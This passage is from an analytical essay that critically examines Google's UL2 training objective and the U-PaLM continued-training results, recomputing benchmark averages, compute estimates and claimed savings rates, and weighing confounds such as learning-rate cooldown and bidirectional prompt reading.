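|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder (GPT-like) | 62.2 | 39.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.35 |
| UL2 decoder | 65.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 2.34 |
| Span-corruption encoder-decoder (T5-like) | 72.0 | 38.5 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 7.23 |
| UL2 encoder-decoder | 73.1 | 41.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 2.55 |

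Tay and colleagues calculated that the UL2 encoder-decoder was 43.6% better overall than the T5-like model and 76.1% better than the GPT-like one. They averaged the percentage gains across nine measures: four fine-tuned scores, four one-shot scores and the loss.

Percentage gains become very large when the baseline is close to zero. On one-shot ToTTo, the GPT-like model scored 0.2 and UL2 scored 6.5, a difference of 6.3 points and a gain of 3,150%. After fine-tuning on the same task, UL2 led by 61.5 to 59.4, a difference of 2.1 points and a gain of 3.5%. Against the T5-like model, UL2's four fine-tuned gains were between 0.4% and 2.6%, while its one-shot gains on SGD and ToTTo were 363% and 210%. The loss added another gain of 184%, mostly because the T5-like model was trained only to fill short gaps, not to write continuous text.

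The nine gains over the T5-like model average 91%. Tay and colleagues report 43.6% because they normalised the gains before averaging, but they don't give the formula. One of their gains over the GPT-like model also looks wrong. They report a gain of 1,754% on one-shot XSum, which implies that the GPT-like model scored about 0.62, but their table of raw scores lists 1.16, which would make the gain 892%.

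The raw scores still show that the UL2 models could make some use of a single example on generation tasks where the GPT-like model got almost nothing right. But even UL2's scores of 6 to 12 are poor, and it's hard to say how many extra parameters or how much extra compute would give the same improvement.

Part of the 76.1% gain also comes from the architecture, because the comparison is between an encoder-decoder and a decoder. When a decoder is trained with the UL2 objective, the gain over the GPT-like model falls to 45.7%. That comparison still changes more than the objective, because the UL2 decoder could read its input in both directions and the GPT-like model could not. A decoder trained only on prefix language modelling could also read its input in both directions, and it scored 42.5 on one-shot SuperGLUE, slightly more than the UL2 decoder. Two-way reading may therefore account for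 the whole SuperGLUE gain, but it doesn't explain the gain on XSum, where the prefix decoder scored only 1.1.

### The loss barely moved

The UL2 and GPT-like decoders, however, had nearly the same loss on ordinary text, which is the quantity that scaling laws predict. The UL2 decoder reached 2.34 nats and the GPT-like decoder 2.35. At this level of loss, the re-fitted Chinchilla law would equate a 0.01-nat improvement with about 11% more compute. This conversion is rough because the law's constants were fitted to other data. The losses are also rounded to two decimals, so the true difference could be close to zero.

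The UL2 encoder-decoder did worse, at 2.55. It also scored worse than encoder-decoders trained on prefix language modelling alone (2.42) or on an equal mix of causal language modelling and span corruption (2.40).

Which result matters more depends on what loss is meant to measure. UL2 matched a causal decoder at next-token prediction, which is impressive because it was trained on that task with less than a third of the tokens. But the two decoders did not perform equally on the one-shot tasks, so loss is not a complete guide to ability. A compute-equivalent gain for UL2 would be near 1 if measured by loss and much larger if measured by one-shot summaries, so a scaling law fitted to loss would miss most of what the new objective changed.

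### Which parts of the mixture mattered

The simpler equal mix of causal language modelling and span corruption also did well. On an encoder-decoder, it was 60.3% better than the GPT-like model and 28.3% better than the T5-like one by the same averaging method, while UL2 was 76.1% and 43.6% better. The equal mix beat UL2 on one-shot SGD (8.7 to 6.6) and ToTTo (7.3 to 6.5). Much of the benefit seems to come from combining gap-filling with some form of text continuation, rather than from UL2's particular seven settings.

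Tay and colleagues also varied the mixture of denoising tasks. Removing S-denoising from a version with spans of 3, 8 and 64 tokens lowered the one-shot XSum score from 11.5 to 7.3. Another version without S-denoising, with no spans longer than 12 tokens, had the best fine-tuned SuperGLUE score of all the variants (73.7) but scored only 2.6 on one-shot XSum. Increasing S-denoising to half of the training examples raised the one-shot XSum score slightly, to 11.8, but lowered the one-shot SuperGLUE score from 41.3 to 38.1. Adding 32-token spans to a mixture of short ones raised the one-shot XSum score from 4.1 to 10.6.

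Small differences in these tables probably mean little. One variant has the same span lengths and removal rates as the final UL2 mixture, and its one-shot scores match those in the main comparison. But its fine-tuned SuperGLUE score is 70.6, which is 2.5 points below the 73.1 in the main comparison. That gap is more than twice UL2's lead over the T5-like model on the same test. The large one-shot differences are less likely to be noise.

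The evidence for mode tokens is mixed. In a test with models trained on 7 billion tokens, UL2 scored 13.5 on one-shot XSum with the R token and 8.9 with the X token, measured by single-word matches. It scored 13.2 without any token, so the right mode added almost nothing, while the wrong one lowered the score by 4.3 points. It's odd that X was the worst choice for writing summaries, since it is labeled as the language generation mode in the released model. On SuperGLUE, the choice hardly mattered, with scores between 38.3 and 38.7.

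### The test at 1 billion parameters

To see whether the gains held at a larger scale, Tay and colleagues trained encoder-decoders with about 1 billion parameters and a GPT-like decoder with about half as many, all on 500 billion tokens. This time the T5-like model beat UL2 on fine-tuned SuperGLUE, 84.7 to 83.3, but UL2 was ahead on the other seven scores. Its leads over T5 were again small after fine-tuning (62.6 to 62.1 on ToTTo, for example) and large in one-shot tests (45.4 to 29.4 on SuperGLUE).

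The GPT-like baseline in this test looks suspicious. It had three times the parameters of the small decoder and about 16 times the training text, so it used about 47 times the compute. Yet its fine-tuned SuperGLUE score rose only from 62.2 to 62.3, and its one-shot score fell from 39.2 to 36.4. The same increase in scale raised the T5-like model's fine-tuned score by almost 13 points. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports much higher one-shot SuperGLUE scores for ordinary causal models of similar size. Its GPT-3 models with 125 million and 356 million parameters averaged 54.4 and 55.1.

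OpenAI may have scored answers more favourably, and it used different training data. Still, a causal model that gains nothing from 47 times the compute is hard to reconcile with scaling laws. This suggests a problem with how that baseline was trained or tested, so UL2's margins over "GPT-like" models are probably too large. The comparison with T5 doesn't have this problem.

### From 1 billion to 20 billion

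For the main model, Tay and colleagues trained a 19.5-billion-parameter encoder-decoder on C4 for slightly more than a month, using 512 of Google's TPUv4 chips. They admit that they put little thought into the exact size and did not monitor the training closely enough to prevent occasional jumps in the loss. They therefore expect the results to understate what the method can do.

After fine-tuning, UL2 20B matched or exceeded the best published results on around 50 tasks. Some of those records belonged to much smaller models, and the team kept fine-tuning new snapshots of the model on a task until one reached the record. These results show that UL2 20B was a strong model but don't explain much about why.

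Fine-tuned SuperGLUE scores allow a more direct comparison across sizes. UL2 20B scored 90.7, while PaLM 62B, a Google decoder with three times the parameters, scored 89.2. But the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 89.9 with plain span corruption, so a small model could beat PaLM 62B without UL2's mixture. The advantage over PaLM more likely comes from gap-filling training or the encoder-decoder architecture, which T5 and UL2 share.

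### The comparison with GPT-3

The claim about GPT-3 concerns *zero-shot* SuperGLUE, where the prompt describes the task but contains no worked examples. Tay and colleagues give two results for UL2, one from a single snapshot of the model and one that takes the best snapshot for each task. They took the GPT-3 and PaLM scores from earlier papers. The last two rows below recalculate the averages without certain tasks:

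| Task | GPT-3 175B | GPT-3 13B | UL2 20B, one snapshot | UL2 20B, best snapshots | PaLM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 66.2 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 68.3 |
| CB | 46.4 | 19.6 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 54.2 |
| ReCoRD | 90.2 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| WSC | 65.4 | 64.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| WiC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 55.2 | 47.0 |
| COPA | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 |
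| MultiRC | 72.9 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| **Average of all eight** | 61.2 | 57.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| **Without WiC** | 70.0 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| **Without WiC and MultiRC** | 69.5 | 64.3 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 69.4 |

WiC is a yes-or-no test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so a model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores about 50. GPT-3's score of zero therefore almost certainly reflects a mismatch between its answers and those the test accepted. OpenAI tried several phrasings and never got good results. GPT-3 scored 49.4 with worked examples in the prompt, and UL2's single-snapshot score was 49.8, both about what guessing would give.

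So UL2's lead comes from WiC, a task on which neither model showed any ability. If GPT-3 were given 50 on WiC, the score expected from random guessing, its average would rise to 67.5, above both UL2 results. Without WiC, GPT-3 leads UL2 by 70.0 to 64.9, and even the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 is slightly ahead of the single UL2 snapshot.

GPT-3's lead on the remaining seven tasks is fragile too, because it depends on MultiRC, a reading test in which a question can have several correct answers. GPT-3's 72.9 is an F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers a model finds with the share of its choices that are correct. A model can do fairly well on it by accepting most of the answers. The smallest GPT-3, with 125 million parameters, had an F1 score of 57.0, well above both UL2 20B and PaLM 8B, but such a small model probably didn't understand the passages better. Without WiC and MultiRC,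 GPT-3 and the single UL2 snapshot score almost the same, 69.5 and 69.7.

Dropping tasks after seeing the results is a questionable way to decide which model is better, and six tasks are too few to separate models with such similar scores. The two models appear to have performed about equally on most of SuperGLUE, and the published ranking probably depends on how two of the tasks were set up.

Tay and colleagues also had more freedom in testing their own model. They chose the best mode token for each task, S for six tasks and R for CB and COPA, and for the higher of the two UL2 averages they also chose the snapshot. Such choices can change scores a lot on small tests. CB has only 56 questions, so UL2's rise from 41.1 to 50.0 is five more correct answers, yet it accounts for about half of the difference between the two averages.

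Zero-shot testing was also GPT-3's weakest setting. By OpenAI's averaging method, which gives a slightly lower figure for the same results, GPT-3 scored 58.2 on SuperGLUE with no examples, 68.9 with one and 73.2 with up to 32. A single example raised its score by more than ten points, several times the gap between UL2 and GPT-3.

### Summaries and step-by-step reasoning

UL2 has a stronger case on one-shot summarisation, although the comparison does not include GPT-3. On XSum, the usual measure (ROUGE-2) counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a summary shares with a reference summary:

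| Model | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|
| T5 XXL (11 billion parameters), adapted to continue text | 2.3 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 5.4 |
| PaLM 8B | 7.9 |
| UL2 20B | 8.6 |
| PaLM 62B | 11.2 |
| PaLM 540B | 12.2 |

UL2 did better than LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with seven times its parameters, and far better than T5. The abstract of *UL2* reports triple the performance of T5, which is true for word pairs, but UL2's score was a little under double T5's on the two other overlap measures. UL2's lead over PaLM 8B, which takes about the same compute to run, was small. Tay and Dehghani's summary for Google's research blog makes that lead look much larger because it gives PaLM 8B's score as 4.5 instead of 7.9. The larger PaLM models, trained with a plain causal objective, were clearly better than UL2.

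Tay and colleagues also tested *chain-of-thought prompting*, which leads a model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Earlier successes had come from models with more than 100 billion parameters, and the technique often made smaller models worse. With it, UL2 20B improved on five of six commonsense and science tests, and its average rose from 37.8 to 48.1.

On arithmetic word problems, the average rose only from 13.5 to 15.3. It reached 27.2 when an external calculator did the calculations, and 36.0 when the team also sampled many answers and took the most common one. Tay and colleagues suggest that the mixture of denoisers may have helped, but they did not train a causal model of the same size to check.

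Tay and colleagues later pretrained the model for 100,000 more steps so that it would no longer need the mode tokens, then fine-tuned it on Flan, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. The fine-tuned model averaged 49.1 across four sets of exam and reasoning scores, compared with 47.6 for an 11-billion-parameter T5 with the same fine-tuning. They describe their model as close to the Flan version of PaLM 62B, for which they list an average of 49.9. However, the four PaLM scores in their table average 52.2, so the gap is about 3 points instead of 0.8.

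### How much compute did UL2 use?

The 20-billion-parameter model trained for 2 million steps on batches of 1,024 examples. Each example had room for 512 input tokens and 512 target tokens. Tay and colleagues put the total at about 1 trillion tokens, which matches 2 million × 1,024 × 512. That counts only the inputs or only the targets, and counting both gives about 2.1 trillion.

Training an encoder-decoder takes about 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, the figure OpenAI used for T5 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The two token counts then give

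3 × (1.95 × 10^10) × (1.05 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

3 × (1.95 × 10^10) × (2.1 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The number of operations spent on actual text is probably in between. When the procedure removes half of a passage, the input and the target are about equally long, and both fill the space allotted to them. When it removes 15%, a full input of 512 tokens has a target of only about 100 tokens, and padding fills the rest of the target's space.

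Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, between 2.6 and 5.1 times as much as UL2. The ratio may be a little lower for some of UL2's scores, because one of the three snapshots Google released comes from step 2.65 million, about a third past the run's stated length.

### What the comparison can show about size

UL2 20B performed about as well as GPT-3 on most of SuperGLUE with a ninth of the parameters and less than half of the compute, so 175 billion parameters were not necessary for this level of performance. It is unclear whether the new objective made up for the smaller size, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data, number of tokens and testing method.

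The number of training tokens alone could explain much of UL2's result against GPT-3. GPT-3 trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal ratio of about 20, which makes it easier for a smaller model to match. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, an ordinary causal decoder with 20 billion parameters and the same objective as GPT-3 would match its loss after about 2 trillion tokens. That would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth less than GPT-3 used.

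PaLM 8B also beats GPT-3 on zero-shot SuperGLUE, with an average of 63.9 against 61.2. It's a causal decoder trained with the older objective, and it has less than half of UL2's parameters. Without WiC and MultiRC, its average is level with those of both GPT-3 and UL2. Beating GPT-3 on this average is therefore not good evidence that UL2's objective is better.

T5 is a better comparison for isolating the effect of the training objective. T5 XXL has 11 billion parameters and, like UL2, is an encoder-decoder that Google trained on C4. Even after extra training to continue text, it averaged 52.5 on zero-shot SuperGLUE, 10.5 points below the single UL2 snapshot. UL2 has 1.8 times as many parameters, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap, because a similar increase in the GPT-3 series, from 6.7 to 13 billion, raised the average by 2.1 points.

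ST-MoE-32B, another Google model, has 269 billion parameters, though it uses only a fraction of them for each token, and it was trained only on span corruption. After fine-tuning, it had the best SuperGLUE score in the comparison, 93.2, but its zero-shot average was 47.6, lower than T5 XXL's. For models trained to fill short gaps, adding some training on continuing text appears to improve prompted performance more than a large increase in size does.

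Causal models already get that practice, so this advantage may not carry over to them. To measure how much size the UL2 objective can replace, researchers would need to train both kinds of model at several sizes, with the same architecture, data and number of tokens, and compare the sizes at which they score equally. Google came closer to such a test in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), when it continued training PaLM with UL2's objective, keeping the architecture and starting model the same.

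## What did 0.1% extra training do to PaLM?

Google trained PaLM 540B, the largest of its PaLM models, on 780 billion tokens. After a short second stage of training with UL2's objective, the model's average score on 26 language tasks rose by almost 3 points. When Google applied the same stage to a copy saved after 329 billion tokens, it scored almost as well as the finished PaLM. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* therefore says the method cuts the compute needed roughly in half.

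The scores improved, but it's unclear how much of that comes from UL2's objective. The second stage also changed how the model reads a prompt and probably cut the learning rate more than tenfold, and the paper has no control that isolates either change. The twofold figure also depends heavily on one test with 56 questions.

### The second stage

The method, UL2R, continues an existing causal model's pretraining with UL2's mixture of denoisers. Google applied it to PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and named the results U-PaLM. The team reused PaLM's own training data, so new text can't explain the gains.

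The team began with all seven of UL2's denoisers but found that a simpler mixture worked well. For the 540B model, half of the examples used prefix language modelling, a quarter used regular denoising and a quarter used extreme denoising, which removes spans of about 32 tokens or up to half of the text. PaLM's vocabulary had no markers for the removed spans, so the team used its last 100 word pieces as markers.

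U-PaLM has the same parameters as PaLM, but it processes the first part of each sequence, up to 1,024 tokens, in both directions. It then predicts up to 1,024 target tokens from left to right.

The 540B run took 20,000 steps with 32 sequences per step. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, that makes 1.31 billion tokens. The learning rate fell from 10^−4 to 10^−6 along a cosine curve.

The 0.1% in the paper's title is roughly right for the largest model. PaLM 540B's training compute was 6 × (5.4 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^11) = 2.527 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2,527 zettaFLOP (1 zettaFLOP is 10^21 FLOP). The paper lists 2,527.2 zettaFLOP for PaLM and 2,529.7 for U-PaLM, an increase of 0.10%. Calculating from the paper's count of extra training tokens gives a slightly larger increase, about 4.2 zettaFLOP or 0.17%. For the 62B model, compute rose from 295.7 to 298.7 zettaFLOP, or 1%.

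The second stage took a larger share of PaLM's chip time, about 0.7%, probably because such small batches use the hardware inefficiently. The 540B run occupied 512 chips for about five days, or 61,000 chip-hours, while half of PaLM's training took 4.4 million chip-hours, according to the paper. The extra chip time is still tiny compared with a twofold saving.

### Reading the saving off the curves

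Google's team calculated what it calls the *savings rate* in four steps:

1. Take snapshots of PaLM from different points in its training, seven for the 8B model and three for the 540B model.
2. Apply UL2R to each snapshot.
3. Plot the average score on 26 tasks against total training compute, with one curve for PaLM and one for U-PaLM.
4. Find a point on each curve with about the same score, and divide PaLM's compute by U-PaLM's.

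At 540B parameters, U-PaLM roughly matched PaLM using about 1,075 zettaFLOP of training compute instead of about 2,500, a savings rate of 2.35. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* rounds this to 2 in its abstract, and kept that claim when it appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in December 2023.

The appendix lists every score behind the 540B curve, so the calculation is easy to check. The table below gives plain averages of those scores, with and without CB, a test of whether a passage supports a claim. The paper's averages are about 2 points lower, without explanation, but the gaps between the models are nearly the same.

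| PaLM's training before UL2R | PaLM | U-PaLM | PaLM, without CB | U-PaLM, without CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 billion tokens | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| 329 billion tokens | 65.9 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| 780 billion tokens | 68.6 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 71.4 |

The 2.35 figure compares U-PaLM in the second row with PaLM in the third, which scores 0.3 points higher. If PaLM's average score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between snapshots, PaLM would match U-PaLM's score at about 2.2 times U-PaLM's compute.

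CB has a much larger effect. At 329 billion tokens, UL2R raised the CB score from 48.2 to 71.4, or 13 more correct answers out of 56. Those 13 answers account for 37% of the gain in the 26-task average. PaLM's CB score had also fallen by 9 points since the previous snapshot, so UL2R started from an unusually low baseline. Without CB, U-PaLM is 1.1 points short of the finished PaLM, and the savings rate drops to about 1.7. For the first snapshot, the savings rate is 2.2 with CB and 1.6 without it.

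A saving of 1.6 or 1.7 for so little extra training would still be remarkable. But three snapshots, with one training run each, are too few to distinguish 1.7 from 2.35 with any confidence.

The gain at 540B also grew with training, from about 1.5 points at the first snapshot to 2.4 and then 2.7. No PaLM 540B was trained beyond 780 billion tokens, so the compute savings at the last snapshot can't be measured directly. If PaLM's average score had kept rising at its most recent pace, matching the finished U-PaLM would have taken about 2.4 times PaLM's compute, or 2.0 times without CB.

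For PaLM 8B, the savings rate was lowest at the beginning and end of training. The team's explanation is that PaLM 8B was levelling off by the end, while PaLM 540B, with only 1.4 training tokens per parameter, still had a lot of room to improve.

### Large gains on a few tasks

The finished U-PaLM 540B beat PaLM on 21 of the 26 tasks, but most of the improvement came from a few of them. CB and four other tests, which ask whether one text follows from another, accounted for 59% of the total gain at the last snapshot and 76% at the first. The two ARC sets of science questions accounted for another 23% at the last snapshot, where the score on the easier set rose from 76.6 to 85.9.

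The results on other tests were similarly uneven:

| Test | PaLM 540B | U-PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 45.9 | 49.9 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 44.8 | 49.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| Natural Questions, with examples in the prompt | 36.0 | 40.1 |
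| TriviaQA, without examples | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 55.3 | 67.0 |
| Snarks (detecting sarcasm) | 69.1 | 86.1 |
| English proverbs | 91.2 | 87.5 |

The 1.4-point MMLU gain is small compared with the 7.6-point gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, which used similar amounts of compute. At 62B, the average on four commonsense tests rose only from 80.5 to 80.7, even though UL2R took a larger share of the training compute at that size.

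Some results depend on the prompt format. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, U-PaLM 540B scored 2.6 points higher than PaLM with no example in the prompt and 1.8 points lower with one.

### The missing control

*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* compares U-PaLM only with PaLM's original training run, which used a much higher learning rate. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports the control run needed to isolate the effect of UL2's objective, in which PaLM would train for the same 20,000 steps at the same learning rates but keep its causal objective.

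*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that PaLM's learning rate started at 0.01 and then fell with the inverse square root of the step number, while its batches grew from 1 million to 4 million tokens. At those batch sizes, 780 billion tokens take between 195,000 and 780,000 steps. In the usual form of this schedule, the rate is 1 divided by the square root of the step number, so PaLM would have finished at about 0.001 to 0.002. UL2R started at 0.0001, which is 11 to 23 times lower than that final rate, and then cut the rate another hundredfold.

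The comparison assumes that both stages used the same optimiser, because the same learning rate can produce different step sizes in different optimisers. PaLM used Adafactor, but the U-PaLM paper doesn't name the optimiser for the second stage.

Google's team also tried a low constant learning rate, which worked about as well as the cosine decay. This suggests that the decay within the second stage hardly mattered. The learning rate itself may still have mattered, because a low constant rate would also be a large drop from the rate in PaLM's own training.

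### How much could the learning rate explain?

Lowering the learning rate near the end of training, known as *annealing* or a *cooldown*, usually improves a model by itself. Each training step uses a small sample of text, so its direction contains random error. A lower rate makes the steps smaller, which lets these errors average out and the parameters settle. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that the loss drops sharply once the cooldown begins. Some, but not all, benchmark scores of a 1-billion-parameter model jumped at the same point. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) notes that larger cuts in the rate often bring steeper drops in loss.

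If the same happened to PaLM, the twofold savings rate was calculated by comparing a model that had a learning rate cooldown with one that didn't. Any developer could then get part of that saving by lowering the learning rate before stopping training.

The closest estimate of the size of this effect comes from *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026). They trained causal models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, either at a constant learning rate or with a final decay to zero. The decay raised the average on seven zero-shot tests by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one. In a second stage on curated text, after pretraining at a constant rate, decaying the rate instead of keeping it constant added 0.1 points at 1B and 2.1 at 8B.

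On these seven tests, all among U-PaLM's 26, UL2R raised PaLM 540B's average by 0.8, 1.4 and 3.1 points at the three snapshots. (The appendix appears to swap the labels of the Winograd and Winogrande tests; these figures follow the main text.) A lower learning rate could therefore plausibly explain all of the gain on these tests at the first snapshot and much of it at the second, but probably not all of it at the last.

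This is only a rough guide, because the effect of decay on test scores is noisy. In Yano and colleagues' 8B experiments, all six decay schedules reached a lower loss than the constant rate, but four of them scored lower on the seven tests.

The cooldown could matter more when measured by loss. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, going from 329 to 780 billion tokens lowers PaLM 540B's loss by only 0.035 nats. The final decay in the 2026 experiments lowered the loss by 0.07 nats at 1B and 0.11 at 8B. If a lower learning rate did even half as much for PaLM, it would lower the loss by as much as the rest of PaLM's training.

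*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) also found an effect of this size. They trained a 610-million-parameter model on 80 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate falling linearly to zero. It reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with the learning rate falling to 10% of its peak. The schedule alone therefore gave a 2.5-fold reduction in training compute, slightly more than the reduction reported for UL2R.

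There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in PaLM 540B. Bergsma and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate to zero helps more when a model trains on more tokens per parameter, and PaLM 540B trained on very few. They also expect it to help less when batches are large, as PaLM's were, because large batches already average out much of the random error.

UL2R was also a very unusual cooldown. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, a cooldown of 10,000 steps in a 200,000-step run nearly matched a full cosine schedule. UL2R had twice as many steps, but its batches held about 65,000 tokens, at most a fifteenth as many as PaLM's, so it covered only 0.17% as many tokens as PaLM's training. The small batches would also have made each step noisier, which offsets some of the benefit of a lower learning rate.

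*Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) analyses simple mathematical models of training and finds that the optimiser alone can determine whether a cooldown helps. The results in *Straight to Zero*, which used the AdamW optimiser, may therefore not carry over to PaLM.

Two of the U-PaLM results are hard to explain by the learning rate alone. First, the gain at 8B shrank towards the end of training, but it should have kept growing with the number of tokens per parameter if the cooldown were the main cause. Second, UL2R raised PaLM's fine-tuned SuperGLUE score from 83.4 to 86.1 at 8B and from 89.5 to 91.4 at 62B, whereas Yano's models did worse after fine-tuning if the learning rate had decayed during pretraining. Something other than the cooldown probably produced at least the fine-tuning improvement.

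### The prompt and the objective

Reading the prompt in both directions is a good candidate for explaining the gain. It lets U-PaLM interpret a passage in light of the question that follows. That should help most when the model has to compare two texts in the prompt, and the five tests that require this supplied most of the gain. This explanation also fits the small experiments in the original UL2 paper, where a decoder trained only on prefix language modelling did as well on one-shot SuperGLUE as one trained on the full mixture.

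Google's team likewise credits two-way attention and prefix language modelling for several of the largest gains, including those on Navigate and on geometric shapes, where the model must identify a shape from drawing commands. But the team never tested prefix language modelling without the gap-filling tasks, or gap-filling with one-way attention, so its results can't separate the effect of prefix language modelling with two-way attention from that of gap-filling.

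One new skill clearly comes from the denoising tasks. U-PaLM can fill several gaps in the middle of a prompt, such as missing steps in a list of instructions, while PaLM ignores the gap marker and continues the text. A lower learning rate or two-way attention wouldn't teach a model to fill marked gaps.

A student project at Stanford includes the control that Google left out. Wang, in *Llama-UL2*, continued training Llama 2 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter causal model, on about 4 billion tokens of web text. One copy trained with UL2's objective and two-way reading of the prompt, and another with the ordinary causal objective. Wang then tested both without examples on four of the tasks from Google's study:

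| Model | Geometric shapes | Navigate | Snarks | Understanding fables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 53.7 | 53.6 | 16.9 |
| With more causal training | 10.0 | 49.6 | 54.1 | 17.5 |
| With UL2 training | 19.5 | 51.8 | 58.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 0.8 | 50.0 | 48.1 | 31.8 |

The UL2 version beat the causal control on all four tasks, so the objective and the two-way reading together seem to add to the gain. But causal training alone accounts for half the gain on geometric shapes and about a quarter of the average gain across the four tasks.

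The evidence is fairly weak. Navigate and Snarks are two-choice tests, so random guessing would score about 50, and the Navigate scores hardly differ from that. The Snarks scores are all multiples of 1/181, which suggests that the test has 181 questions and the UL2 version got eight more right than the control. Wang gives the length of the causal run as 2 billion tokens in one place and 4 billion in another, and doesn't say which learning rates it used. The text was probably new to the training run and perhaps of lower quality than Meta's. On two standard tests, BoolQ and PIQA, both retrained copies did slightly worse than the original.

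### Did abilities emerge in smaller models?

Researchers call an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance up to a certain model size and then rise. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* reports that UL2R lowers that size.

U-PaLM 540B beat PaLM 540B on 19 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and raised the average score from 64.3 to 67.7. Two of the tasks, Navigate and Snarks, accounted for 38% of the gain. On some tasks, such as checking a claim against evidence, scores began to rise at 62B instead of 540B. U-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 540B on Navigate and geometric shapes. Wei and Tay (2022) note in *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* that all other models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP were close to chance on Navigate, while U-PaLM was more than 10 points above it.

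These results show that a model's size and training compute don't determine the point at which its scores start to rise sharply. However, Google's team chose tasks where PaLM's scores were flat up to 62B or where even PaLM 540B did badly. Some of those low scores may reflect bad luck or an awkward prompt format, in which case almost any retraining could look like a breakthrough. The 8B model's win on Navigate is also less impressive than it sounds, since PaLM 540B scored only 55.3 on a two-choice test.

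UL2R also probably didn't create these abilities, because the second stage was very short and used no new sources of text. More likely, PaLM already had much of what it needed for these tasks, and UL2R made that easier to use, through two-way reading or a better response to the prompt. Wang's causal control is consistent with this, since Llama 2 7B went from 0% to 10% on geometric shapes without any change of objective.

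A flat score can wrongly suggest that a model lacks an ability. PaLM 8B would have looked incapable of the Navigate task, but a second stage of training with roughly 1% extra compute raised its score well above chance.

### Better scores or better scaling?

Google's team measured scaling by task scores instead of loss because scores are closer to what users care about, and because the loss on UL2's tasks isn't comparable with the loss on next-token prediction. The team also cites earlier work in which loss and task performance did not always improve together.

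The team could still have compared the two models' next-token loss, as the original UL2 paper did for its small models. In Wang's experiments, next-token loss rose slightly during short UL2 runs but fell over the longer run of 4 billion tokens. Google's 540B run used only 1.3 billion tokens, so it's hard to guess whether PaLM's loss rose or fell.

Without that measurement, the results can't show whether U-PaLM beats a loss-based scaling law. Despite the paper's title, the team didn't fit a scaling law to the scores either. It compared two curves, each with three points at 540B.

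Those points also come from a single model at different stages of training, and PaLM 540B was far from compute-optimal. Under the re-fitted Chinchilla law, a model with about 117 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion training tokens would match the finished PaLM's loss with 1.7 times less compute. A better split between model size and data would have saved about as much compute as UL2R did, excluding CB. To show that UL2R moves the compute-performance frontier, Google would have needed to apply it to models near the optimal split. The results also don't show whether UL2R changes the optimal split, because the savings rates compare models of the same size.

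The paper also leaves open whether UL2's objective would help as much from the start of training. Its appendix suggests that a model may benefit from learning ordinary text prediction first and gap-filling later, and that training from scratch would need a much larger share of text prediction in the mixture. Google didn't test either idea on PaLM because of the cost of training another 540-billion-parameter model.

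## Did later work confirm the gains from mixed objectives?

Later work only partly confirmed the gains. Models trained on gap-filling alongside causal language modelling learn to fill gaps with little or no harm to their ordinary text prediction, but they don't get better at that prediction. In the one direct test of UL2's mixture against causal training on code, UL2 did much worse. Gap-filling has worked better in models that developers later fine-tune, though some of that advantage probably comes from reading the prompt in both directions.

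All of these tests used enough fresh text that repetition probably mattered little.

### Fine-tuning reversed the ranking

The early evidence dates from 2022 and 2023 and comes from models that are small by current standards. A month before the UL2 paper appeared, *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared three architectures: a causal decoder, a decoder that reads its prompt in both directions, and an encoder-decoder. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion, so that all took about the same compute to train. Each model was trained on 168 billion tokens of C4, either by continuing text or by T5's span corruption.

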